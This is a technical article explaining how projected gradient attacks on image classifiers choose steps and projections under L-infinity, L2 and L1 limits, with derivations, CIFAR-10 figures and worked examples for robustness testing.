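# Steps and projections in iterative adversarial attacks under L-infinity, L2 and L1 constraints

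## The attack problem and three ways to limit a change

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack adds a small, computed change to the image so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still give the right one. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test classifiers. If a strong attack limited to changes of a given size fails on most images, they call the classifier robust to changes of that size. The most common attacks work in rounds. In each round, the attacker moves the image a little in a direction that increases the classifier's error, then pulls it back if the total change exceeds the limit. Both operations depend on how the attacker measures the size of a change.

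Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so it is a list of d = 3,072 numbers. Each number, called a coordinate, gives the brightness of one colour channel of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Image files store 256 levels per coordinate, so radii are often written as fractions of 255.

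The attacker needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, and the loss L provides it. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 a loss of about 2.3. Write x for the clean image, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation, the list of 3,072 changes that the attacker adds. The attack problem is then:

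maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

The first condition keeps the size of the perturbation within a radius ε. The second keeps the result a valid image by requiring every coordinate to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses the optimisation term "box constraint" for this second condition, and the set [0,1]^d is therefore called the valid box.

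*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed the problem as finding the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that produces a chosen wrong label while staying in the valid box. The later form limits the size of the change and looks for the most damage within that limit, which is the same for every image and classifier. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) placed this maximisation inside a larger problem, where the attacker picks the most damaging allowed δ for each image and the trainer picks the network's parameters to minimise that damage.

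The attacker in this setting knows the network completely, so it can compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the 3,072 coordinates. The entry g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as coordinate i gets brighter. Brightening a coordinate with a large positive entry therefore raises the loss quickly, as does darkening one with a large negative entry.

### What each norm counts

A norm assigns one number, a size, to a whole list of changes. Three are in common use:

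- The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change in any coordinate.
- The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary Euclidean length.
- The L1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes.

For the three changes (0.3, −0.1, 0), the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms are 0.3, about 0.32 and 0.4. The norm ball of radius ε is the set of perturbations whose norm is at most ε. The feasible set is the part of this ball, centred on the clean image, that lies inside the valid box. It contains the images an attacker may give to the classifier.

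An L-infinity limit lets every coordinate change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to show why this is dangerous. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the output by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity norm stays at ε, so thousands of invisible input changes can add up to a large change in the output.

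An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates, which engineers call the energy of the change. With ε = 0.5, the energy can be at most 0.25. The attacker can reach this limit by moving one coordinate by 0.5, 25 coordinates by 0.1 each, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each. Because of the squaring, one large change uses more of the limit than several small changes that add up to the same amount, which favours spreading the change over many coordinates.

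An L1 limit caps the total change across all coordinates, and the attacker can concentrate that change in a few coordinates or spread it over many. Moving one coordinate by 0.5 uses as much of the budget as moving fifty by 0.01. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) stress in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that the limit doesn't determine how the change is distributed, but the attacks they ran concentrated it heavily. They measured spread by dividing the squared L1 norm by the squared L2 norm, which gives k when k coordinates change by equal amounts. For an L1 attack on a CIFAR-10 network, with a total change of at most 4, the median ratio was about 37, while each image has 3,072 coordinates. The median largest single change was 0.31, nearly a third of the way from black to white.

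Physical attacks differ in a similar way. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares its own method with an attack on face recognition that uses printed glasses frames. The paper's method may change every pixel, but only slightly, while the glasses attack may change only the pixels of the frames but can change them a lot.

### The shapes of the balls

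With two coordinates, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a square standing on a corner. With three coordinates, they become a cube, a solid sphere and an octahedron, which looks like two pyramids joined at their bases.

The corners matter most for an attack. At a corner of the cube, every coordinate has moved by the full ε, while at a corner of the octahedron, the change in one coordinate uses the whole budget and the others have not moved. The cube has 8 corners and the octahedron has 6, but the gap widens quickly with dimension. In d dimensions, the L-infinity ball has 2^d corners and the L1 ball has 2d, which is only 6,144 for CIFAR-10. The sphere has no corners, so no coordinate gets special treatment.

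The L1 ball is also very spiky in high dimensions. With a radius of 12 and 3,072 coordinates, its corners lie at Euclidean distance 12 from the centre, but the middle of each face is only about 0.22 away.

The valid box cuts these shapes differently. Under L-infinity with a radius of 8/255, it matters only for coordinates that start within 8/255 of black or full brightness. The L1 ball loses much more. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) drew the three-dimensional case, an octahedron of radius 1 around a random point of the unit cube, next to the part of it that lies inside the cube. The two shapes look quite different because all six tips of the octahedron stick out of the cube unless the point is exactly on the cube's surface. The same happens on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12, since reaching any corner of the L1 ball would mean changing one coordinate by 12, and no coordinate can change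 by more than 1.

### The usual radii

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, fixed the CIFAR-10 radii at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Earlier researchers had chosen these values so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. For L1 the common value is 12, which Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) used in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, alongside 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2.

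The limits 0.031, 0.5 and 12 are measured in different norms, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a looser limit. The square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so a corner of the L-infinity ball has L2 length 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Its L1 length is 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4. The table gives similar conversions for all three limits, taking the valid box into account.

| Limit | Largest change to one coordinate | Change per coordinate if spread evenly | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 length |
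|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 (8 levels of 255) | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 (2.3 levels) | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 0.004 (1 level) | 3.46 | 12 |

The L1 budget of 12 allows the smallest change per coordinate of the three budgets when it is spread evenly, barely one stored level. The same budget can instead switch 12 coordinates from black to full brightness, enough to turn four black pixels white. If the coordinates start at mid-grey, each can move by only 0.5, so the budget covers 24 of them. The largest L2 length in the last row, 3.46, is the square root of 12 and comes from changing 12 coordinates by 1 each.

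None of the three feasible sets contains another, so robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple two-class task in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). One strong input equals the label, +1 or −1, at least half of the time, and many weak inputs are noisy and only slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that reads only the strong input withstands any L-infinity change below 1, but an L1 change of size 2 can flip that input. Overturning a classifier that adds up the weak inputs takes a large L1 change, but only a tiny L-infinity change, which can shift every input slightly. No classifier for this task does better than chance when its accuracy is averaged over suitable attacks of both kinds.

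They found a milder version of the conflict on CIFAR-10, with the smaller radii of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.84) for L1. A network trained on L-infinity attacks labelled 71.0% of test images correctly under L-infinity attacks. When the attacker could choose the more damaging of an L-infinity and an L1 change for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%.

### The two-line attack

Solving the maximisation exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, so attackers climb step by step. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from δ = 0 or from a random point of the ball, computes the gradient g at the current image x + δ, and then does two things:

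1. Step: u = δ + α · s(g)
2. Project: δ = P(u)

Here α is the step size, and s turns the gradient into a direction suited to the norm. P returns the allowed perturbation nearest to u in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the ball. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where one usually lowers a function, but the attacker's steps ascend because the aim is to raise the loss. They may not reach the highest point in the feasible set, because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks.

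The method began as a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It computes the gradient once and moves every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats that step with a much smaller size, one level on the 0–255 pixel scale. After each step, it clips every coordinate to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. A year later, Mądry and colleagues recognised this iteration as projected gradient descent (PGD), started it from random points in the ε-ball, and argued from experiments that attackers who use only gradients would rarely find much stronger attacks. Most papers now mean this version when they refer to PGD under L-infinity.

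The L2 version differs only in its step direction and projection, and it also has a standard form. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could therefore specify their L-infinity and L2 attacks together by giving a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts. The direct L1 counterpart, however, is very inefficient because each step changes a single coordinate, as Tramèr and Boneh showed in 2019. They proposed a replacement, Maini and colleagues used another variant, and in 2021 Croce and Hein wrote that PGD for L1 still had no established standard form.

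### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the feasible set. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so papers report the share of images still classified correctly after a particular attack. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. For a given classifier, a lower figure therefore means a stronger attack, and the best available estimate is the lowest figure that any valid attack has reached.

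One network trained by Mądry and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters. It classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With every attack limited to the same radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the single sign step, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with only the single step would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

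Attack success rate is the share of images the classifier originally got right that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. In the experiments of Shirian and colleagues, for instance, a CIFAR-10 network labelled 9,497 of 10,000 clean images correctly, and an L1 attack with a budget of 4 succeeded on 96.04% of those. The network still labelled about 376 images correctly, a robust accuracy of 3.8%.

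Either figure is hard to interpret without the norm and the radius. Croce and Hein trained a network against L1 attacks, then tested it at two radii, using the same set of attacks for both. Its robust accuracy was 70.6% at a radius of 8 and 60.3% at 12.

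## Finding the best small step under each norm

Each round of PGD moves the perturbation by α · s(g), and the best direction s(g) depends on the norm. To find it, the attacker replaces the loss near the current image with a linear approximation:

L(x + δ + v, y) ≈ L(x + δ, y) + g·v

Here v is the step, and g·v is the inner product: multiply each coordinate's change by its gradient entry and add up the results. The approximation has no maximum on its own, because doubling v doubles g·v. The attacker therefore fixes a step size α and solves a limited problem:

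maximise g·v over v, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ α

The solution is the steepest step for that norm. It is the point of the norm's ball of radius α that lies furthest in the direction of g, which is a corner for the L-infinity cube and the L1 octahedron. Maini and colleagues define the steps of their attacks as solutions to this problem, and note that attackers normally use the same norm for the step as for the limit on the whole perturbation.

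### Deriving the three steps

Under an L-infinity limit, no coordinate can move by more than α, so coordinate i contributes at most α|g_i|. Adding these up gives

g·v ≤ α(|g_1| + … + |g_d|) = α‖g‖₁

The step v = α sign(g) reaches this bound because every coordinate contributes its maximum. If a gradient entry is zero, moving that coordinate does not change the approximation, and the usual convention sign(0) = 0 leaves it unchanged.

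For L2, scale both vectors to length 1 and look at the squared distance between them. It can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

0 ≤ ‖g/‖g‖₂ − v/‖v‖₂‖₂² = 2 − 2 g·v / (‖g‖₂‖v‖₂)

Therefore g·v ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂ ≤ α‖g‖₂. Equality requires v to point in the same direction as g and have length α, so the only maximizer is v = α g/‖g‖₂.

Under an L1 limit, the coordinates share one budget. A unit of change in coordinate i buys at most |g_i|, and no coordinate offers more than the largest entry, so

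g·v ≤ (|v_1| + … + |v_d|) · max|g_i| ≤ α‖g‖∞

The attacker reaches the bound by changing only the coordinate j with the largest |g_j|, using a step of α sign(g_j). If several coordinates tie for the largest |g_j|, the attacker can divide α among them in any proportion, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

The gain of a steepest step is always α‖g‖_*, where g is the gradient and ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that limits the step. The dual norm of g is the largest inner product of g with any vector whose limiting norm is 1. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual.

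### An example with four coordinates

Take an image with only four coordinates, the gradient g = (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and a step size of 1.

- The L-infinity step is (1, −1, 1, 1), and it gains 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5.
- The gradient has Euclidean length √21.25 ≈ 4.61. Dividing by it gives the L2 step (0.87, −0.43, 0.22, 0.11), which gains 4.61.
- The L1 step is (1, 0, 0, 0), and it gains 4.

An attacker with an L-infinity limit could also scale the raw gradient until its largest entry is 1, which gives the step (1, −0.5, 0.25, 0.125). This step gains 21.25/4 ≈ 5.31, which is 29% less than the sign step, because three of its four coordinates are smaller than the limit allows. The table gives the gain of each direction after scaling it to size 1 in each norm.

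| Direction | L-infinity size 1 | L2 size 1 | L1 size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Gradient | 5.31 | 4.61 | 2.83 |
| Largest coordinate only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The direction derived for each norm performs best in that norm's column. Comparing values across a row is not very informative, because a size limit of 1 is much looser under L-infinity than under L1.

With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, an evenly spread gradient favours the L-infinity attacker, while a concentrated one favours the L2 and L1 attackers. Suppose all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude m. A single steepest step as large as the whole radius then gains 96.4m under L-infinity (radius 8/255), 27.7m under L2 (0.5) and 12m under L1 (12). If only one entry is nonzero, with magnitude M, the gains are 0.031M, 0.5M and 12M, although the limits on valid pixel values would cut the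 last to at most M.

### Norms between L1 and L-infinity

The three norms belong to a family. For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm raises the absolute changes to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. L-infinity is the limit as p grows. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Hölder's inequality covers every such pair:

g·v ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖v‖_p

For 1 < p < ∞, the proof starts from Young's inequality, ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b, where equality holds only if a^p = b^q. Put a = |v_i|/‖v‖_p and b = |g_i|/‖g‖_q, and add over all coordinates. The right-hand side becomes 1/p + 1/q = 1, which is Hölder's inequality after multiplying out. Equality requires |v_i|^p to be proportional to |g_i|^q in every coordinate, with matching signs. Taking the p-th root, and using q/p = q − 1, gives the steepest step:

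v_i = α sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this formula in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, with the exponent in the equivalent form 1/(p − 1). The exponent controls how strongly the step favours large gradient entries. At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the step is the normalised gradient. As p grows, the exponent falls to 0 and every nonzero entry counts equally, which gives the sign step. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and only the entry largest in magnitude remains. The paper's formula for this last case omits the sign, which the step needs when that entry is negative.

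In the four-coordinate example, p = 4 gives an exponent of 1/3 and the step (0.89, −0.70, 0.56, 0.44), with a gain of 5.74. With p = 1.25, the exponent is 4 and the step is (0.97, −0.06, 0.004, 0.0002), which is close to the L1 step and gains 4.03.

The intermediate steps also change more smoothly with the gradient. When a gradient entry goes from negative to positive, the sign step for that coordinate jumps from −α to α, while the step for finite p passes continuously through zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses this continuity in fast adversarial training, which attacks each training image with a single step.

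### Why attackers discard the gradient's length

The L2 step points along the gradient g, but attackers divide g by its length because that length varies widely between inputs. *Gradient Attacks*, an AI Village tutorial using inputs with 3,072 coordinates, reports lengths from 0.000002 to 0.003 on its samples, a factor of 1,500. Suppose an attacker skipped the division and added a fixed multiple of g, chosen so that the longest of these gradients gave a step of 0.05. The image with the shortest gradient would then move about 0.00003 per step and need 15,000 steps in a straight line to reach an L2 radius of 0.5. With normalised steps of 0.05, both images can reach that radius in ten steps.

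Much of this variation in gradient length comes from the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the score difference between the wrong and the right class, where p here means the probability of the true label. When the network is confident in the true label, 1 − p is close to zero, so the gradient is short. The factor is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, although the direction that raises the loss may be the same. Maini and colleagues say they use steepest steps because the gradient is short at the clean image.

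Gradient lengths can differ even more between models. Suppose a two-class network's score favours the right class by 2, and a second network multiplies all the scores by 10. Both networks give every image the same label. The factor 1 − p falls from about 0.12 to about 0.000000002, so the second network's gradient is nearly six million times shorter, even though its scores are ten times steeper. An attack using raw gradients would barely move, making the second network look robust when its decisions are the same as the first's. The normalised and sign steps are identical for both networks, as long as the computer can still represent the gradient. If it rounds the entries to zero, normalising can't recover a direction.

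### The textbook step also scales with the dual norm

Optimisation textbooks usually mean something slightly different by steepest descent. TTIC's *Lecture 7* (2026), from a convex optimisation course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, derives both versions. In the textbook version, a penalty on large steps replaces the hard limit. Written for ascent, the problem is to maximise

g·v − ‖v‖² / (2η)

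where η is the learning rate. For a step of size r, the best direction is the one already found, and it turns the expression into r‖g‖_* − r²/(2η). This is largest at r = η‖g‖_*. The textbook step therefore has the same direction as the attack step, but its size follows the dual norm of the gradient.

With η = 0.1, the textbook L-infinity step for the example gradient moves every coordinate by 0.75. The L2 step is 0.1g, which has length 0.46, and the L1 step moves only the first coordinate, by 0.4. If the gradient becomes 1,000 times shorter, all three steps shrink by the same factor, while the attack's steps stay the same size.

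That shrinking helps near a smooth peak, where the gradient and the step size go to zero together. A fixed-size step keeps jumping across the peak. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) point out in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* that the sign method converges with a constant learning rate if each step is scaled by ‖g‖₁, but not without that scaling. This matters less for attacks than for training, because the highest loss in the feasible set often lies on its edge, where the gradient is not zero and the projection stops the motion. The attacker can also keep the best image found along the way. A fixed step size also makes it easier to choose the number of steps, since α and ε are in the same units and ε/α, rounded up, is the fewest steps that can carry the perturbation from zero to the edge.

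### Where the linear approximation breaks down

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is exact at any size. The loss rises with the score difference, which is linear in the input, so if we ignore the box of valid inputs, one step of size ε gives the most damaging perturbation in the L-infinity ball. The same holds for the L2 and L1 steps in their own balls. With several outputs, this can fail even for a linear model. Lyu and colleagues give the example of linear regression, where the attacker has to maximise the length of an error vector. This length is a convex function of the perturbation, and maximising a convex function is hard in general.

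For other models the gradient changes along the way. A smoothness constant K bounds the effect, if the loss has one:

|L(x + δ + v, y) − L(x + δ, y) − g·v| ≤ (K/2)‖v‖²

The true gain of a steepest step is then at least α‖g‖_* − Kα²/2, so the step is guaranteed to raise the loss when α is below 2‖g‖_*/K. Halving the step halves the linear gain but quarters the error bound. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) similarly shows that, for a single attack of size ε, the sign and normalised-gradient steps come within an error of order ε² of the best perturbation. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, have kinks where the gradient jumps, so the bound is only a rough guide for them.

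Curvature can make the sign step worse than another step of the same L-infinity size. Suppose the true change in the loss in the example is g·v − ‖v‖₂². The sign step of size 1 then gains 7.5 − 4 = 3.5, while the raw gradient scaled to the same L-infinity size gains 5.31 − 1.33 = 3.98. At a step size of 0.1, the sign step gains more than the scaled gradient, 0.71 compared with 0.52. The sign is the best direction only while the step is short enough for the linear term to dominate, which is one reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

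*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives an exact counterpart of the formula for curved losses. It is a fixed-point equation in which the best perturbation in the Lp ball equals the steepest step of size ε, computed from the gradient at the perturbed image. The equation holds when the maximum is on the edge of the ball and the gradient there is nonzero. An attacker can't solve it directly, because computing that gradient requires knowing the best perturbation, but can start from a guess and iterate.

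### When the sign direction suits the curvature

Balles and colleagues asked when sign steps beat ordinary gradient steps in minimisation without any limit on the total change. They compared the textbook versions through the improvement that smoothness guarantees, which is ‖g‖₂²/(2K₂) for the gradient step and ‖g‖₁²/(2K∞) for the sign step. K₂ and K∞ are the smoothness constants measured in the L2 and L-infinity norms. K∞ is never smaller than K₂ and can be up to d times as large, which counts against the sign. In its favour, ‖g‖₁ is never smaller than ‖g‖₂. The ratio of the two guarantees is

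‖g‖₁² / (d‖g‖₂²) × dK₂/K∞

The first factor is the density of the gradient. It ranges from 1/d, when only one entry is nonzero, to 1, when all entries have equal magnitude. For g = (4, −2, 1, 0.5), it is 56.25/85 ≈ 0.66.

The second factor depends on the curvature, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature is the same in all directions, K∞ = dK₂ and the ratio is 0.66, so the gradient step has the better guarantee. *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory* (2026) also finds that the sign can have no advantage under equal curvature. If the curvature is instead 1 along three of four coordinate axes and 100 along the fourth, then K₂ = 100, K∞ = 103, and the ratio rises to 0.66 × 400/103 ≈ 2.6, which favours the sign. If the strongly curved direction runs diagonally, with equal parts of all four coordinates, K∞ becomes 400 and the ratio falls back to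 0.66, although the four curvatures are unchanged.

Balles and colleagues therefore name two conditions that favour sign descent, which are that a few directions curve far more than the average and that the curvature partly aligns with the coordinate axes. They confirmed this by running each method for 100 iterations on artificial quadratic functions. Gradient descent did much better on evenly curved, rotated problems, and sign descent did better on unevenly curved problems whose curvature was nearly aligned with the axes.

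The argument that deep networks meet both conditions rests on studies of the training loss as a function of the network's weights. An attacker increases the loss as a function of the pixels, where its curvature may differ. The case for the sign step in an L-infinity attack doesn't depend on the curvature argument, because it follows from the L-infinity limit itself. Experiments are needed to measure how much less effective an attack is in practice when something else replaces the sign.

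### Steps and projections can use different geometries

PGD chooses each step using the attack's norm but always projects in Euclidean distance. The step and the projection therefore measure distance the same way in L2 attacks, but not in L-infinity or L1 attacks.

The standard convergence proof for projected gradient methods needs Euclidean distance for both the step and the projection. When a convex function is minimised over a convex set, the proof tracks the distance from the current point to a solution. For a smooth function, a gradient step with a small enough learning rate does not increase this distance, as TTIC's notes prove. The projection does not increase it either, because Euclidean projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart. *Lecture Notes* (2026), a text on convex optimisation, uses this property of the projection, called nonexpansiveness, to prove that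 the projected method converges.

The first half of the argument does not hold for sign steps. *Non-Euclidean Broximal Point Method* (2025) studies an idealised method that minimises the function exactly within a small ball at every step. With an L-infinity ball, even this method need not get closer to the solution on a convex quadratic function of two variables. TTIC's convergence result for general norms therefore assumes that the iterates stay within a bounded distance of the solution, whereas the proof for Euclidean steps establishes this bound.

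Using different norms for the step and the constraint set can also keep an attack from ever reaching a solution. *Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization* (Yang and Lai, 2026) gives an example on the unit circle in which L1 steps followed by Euclidean projection never leave a point that is not a solution. The same can happen on a filled disc, the L2 ball in two dimensions. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere and the perturbation starts at (1, 0). The L1 step increases the first coordinate and the projection returns it to 1, so the perturbation stays at (1, 0), where the linear gain is 2. The best point of the disc is (0.89, 0.45), with a gain of 2.24. Sign steps also miss this point. Even if the perturbation starts there, they move it toward (0.71, 0.71), where the gain is 2.12.

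A more serious failure can occur when the constraint set is not convex. *Fully Convergent Projection-based Methods with Momentum under Nonconvex Geometric Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which the number of nonzero coordinates is limited. Every sufficiently short step in the chosen direction lowers the function, but projecting the new point back onto the set raises the function above its starting value. A routine that keeps shortening the step until the function decreases could run forever.

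Matching the step to the ball avoids these particular traps. Under L-infinity, the projection treats each coordinate separately, so PGD stalls only if every coordinate either has a zero gradient entry or is at a limit with the gradient pointing outwards. In that case, no small move within the ball could increase the linear approximation. Under L2, the normalised step is a positive multiple of the gradient, so the method is ordinary projected gradient ascent with a learning rate that changes from step to step. When the L1 ball is the only constraint, the single-coordinate step stalls on the boundary only at a corner that maximises the linear approximation over the ball.

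These facts describe where the attack can stop, but they don't establish whether it gets there or how fast. A network's loss is also not concave in the perturbation, so even the Euclidean theory would guarantee at most that the attack reaches a point where small moves don't help.

Under L1, the best small step can fail because pixel values must also stay within the valid box. If the coordinate with the largest gradient entry is already at full brightness and the gradient points towards brighter values, the projection cancels the step even though budget remains, and the next iteration picks the same coordinate again. Maini and colleagues prevent this loop by choosing only among coordinates that still have room to move. Croce and Hein instead add the box constraint to the linear problem, which spreads the step over several coordinates.

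## Running the attack under L-infinity and L2 limits

Under L-infinity and L2 limits, attackers can use the steepest steps without modification, and the whole attack takes about ten lines of code.

### The L-infinity attack

For a clean image x, a radius ε, a step size α and T steps, the procedure is:

1. Start from δ = 0, or draw each δ_i at random between −ε and ε and clip x + δ to the valid box.
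2. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradient g. Save the image if the network mislabels it. Until that happens, save the image with the highest loss so far.
3. Step: u = δ + α sign(g).
4. Project: clip each u_i to the range from −ε to ε, then clip x + u to the valid box. The remaining change is the new δ.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 T times, then run the network once more to check the last image.

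Line 2 puts the predicted label before the loss because robust accuracy depends only on whether that label is correct. Suppose there are three classes, with the true class listed first. If the network gives them probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the loss is 0.92 and the predicted label is correct. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the predicted label is wrong.

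In line 3, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient entry moves by exactly α, whether the entry is 5 or 0.000005. A coordinate whose entry keeps its sign reaches its limit within 2ε/α steps, rounded up, and stays there. If every coordinate did this, the perturbation would end at a corner of the ball. In an attack with radius 8/255 on a robust CIFAR-10 network, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found 31.7% of coordinates at the limit after one step, 74.5% after three and 86.9% after seven.

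Clipping can shorten or cancel a coordinate's move, but it can't make the coordinate move against the sign of its gradient entry. The old δ_i already lies within the limits, so the clipped value lies between δ_i and u_i. The same holds for clipping to the valid box.

Coordinates whose gradient entries change sign step back and forth instead. With a fixed step size, each coordinate can take only a finite number of values, so the attack must eventually return to an earlier image and repeat the same steps forever. Stopping at that point doesn't change the result. It can save many iterations, since an accurate evaluation may need to allow thousands, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

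### The L2 attack

Three lines change:

- Start: use δ = 0, or draw 3,072 numbers from a normal distribution and scale the list to length ε. Then clip x + δ to the valid box.
- Step: u = δ + α g / (‖g‖₂ + c), where c is a tiny positive constant.
- Project: if ‖u‖₂ is larger than ε, multiply u by ε/‖u‖₂. Then clip x + u to the valid box.

The random start lies on the sphere because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. With 3,072 coordinates, half of the volume lies within the outermost 0.023% of the radius.

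Attack code usually processes many images at once, but it must compute the gradient length for the step and the perturbation length for the projection separately for each image. The constant c prevents division by zero when a gradient is zero, which would produce an invalid number that spreads to every later step. It has to be much smaller than the length of any nonzero gradient. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, shows that averaging the loss over a batch of B images divides each image's gradient by B. The shortest gradient in the AI Village samples had length 0.000002. A batch of 1,000 would shrink it to 0.000000002, and with c = 0.00000001 the image would move only a sixth of the intended distance. Summing the losses instead of averaging them avoids this.

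The final clipping moves coordinates only towards the clean image, so the result stays inside the ball, but it may not be the nearest allowed point. Some attacks clip to the valid range only once, after the last step, as in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025). The final image is still allowed, but the attack may have computed gradients at images with pixel values outside that range.

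Once the perturbation lies on the sphere, a step that points outwards can't lengthen it any further. Rescaling cancels the outward part of the step, and the sideways part turns the perturbation towards the gradient. If θ is the angle between δ and g, one iteration turns δ by an angle φ with

tan φ = α sin θ / (ε + α cos θ)

With α = ε/4 and a gradient at right angles to δ, the step turns δ by 14 degrees. If θ is zero, δ does not turn, and no small move within the ball would raise the linear approximation. If cos θ is below −α/(2ε), the gradient points inwards steeply enough that the new point lies inside the ball and needs no rescaling.

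Rescaling shrinks all coordinates by the same factor. Unlike clipping, it can therefore shrink a coordinate even when its gradient entry points outwards, which leaves more of the budget for coordinates with larger gradient entries.

Sun compared this gradual turning with a cruder rule that replaces the whole perturbation in each round with ε times the normalised gradient. The attack tried to widen the gap between numerical solvers of fluid equations and networks trained to imitate them. In one probe with the Navier–Stokes equations, the final error was 255 when steps were added and 85 when the perturbation was replaced. After the perturbation first reached the sphere, the error rose by another 43 with adding and fell by 51 with replacing. With the simpler Burgers equation, replacing did slightly better, 7.07 against 6.34. Sun attributes the difference to the shape of the high-loss region,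 which was broad for Burgers and narrow for Navier–Stokes.

Researchers can rarely check whether an attack has found the best direction, but Stevinson and colleagues could do so for small linear networks that compress many classes into few dimensions. For these networks, a formula gives the L2 perturbation that most increases one class's score relative to another's. The cosine similarity between this perturbation and the one PGD found was 0.97 with 6 classes and 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 dimensions. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions scored 0.

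### Two iterations by hand

Take an image with two coordinates, both at 0.5, and suppose a perturbation (a, b) raises the loss by

4a + 3b − 25a²

The gradient is then (4 − 50a, 3), where a is the first coordinate, so the sign of its first entry flips at a = 0.08. Both attacks start from zero with a radius of 0.1. The L-infinity attack uses steps of 0.06 and the L2 attack uses steps of 0.1.

| Attack and iteration | Gradient | After the step | After the projection | Rise in loss |
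|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1 | (4, 3) | (0.06, 0.06) | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.33 |
| L-infinity, 2 | (1, 3) | (0.12, 0.12) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| L2, 1 | (4, 3) | (0.08, 0.06) | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.34 |
| L2, 2 | (0, 3) | (0.08, 0.16) | (0.045, 0.089) | 0.397 |

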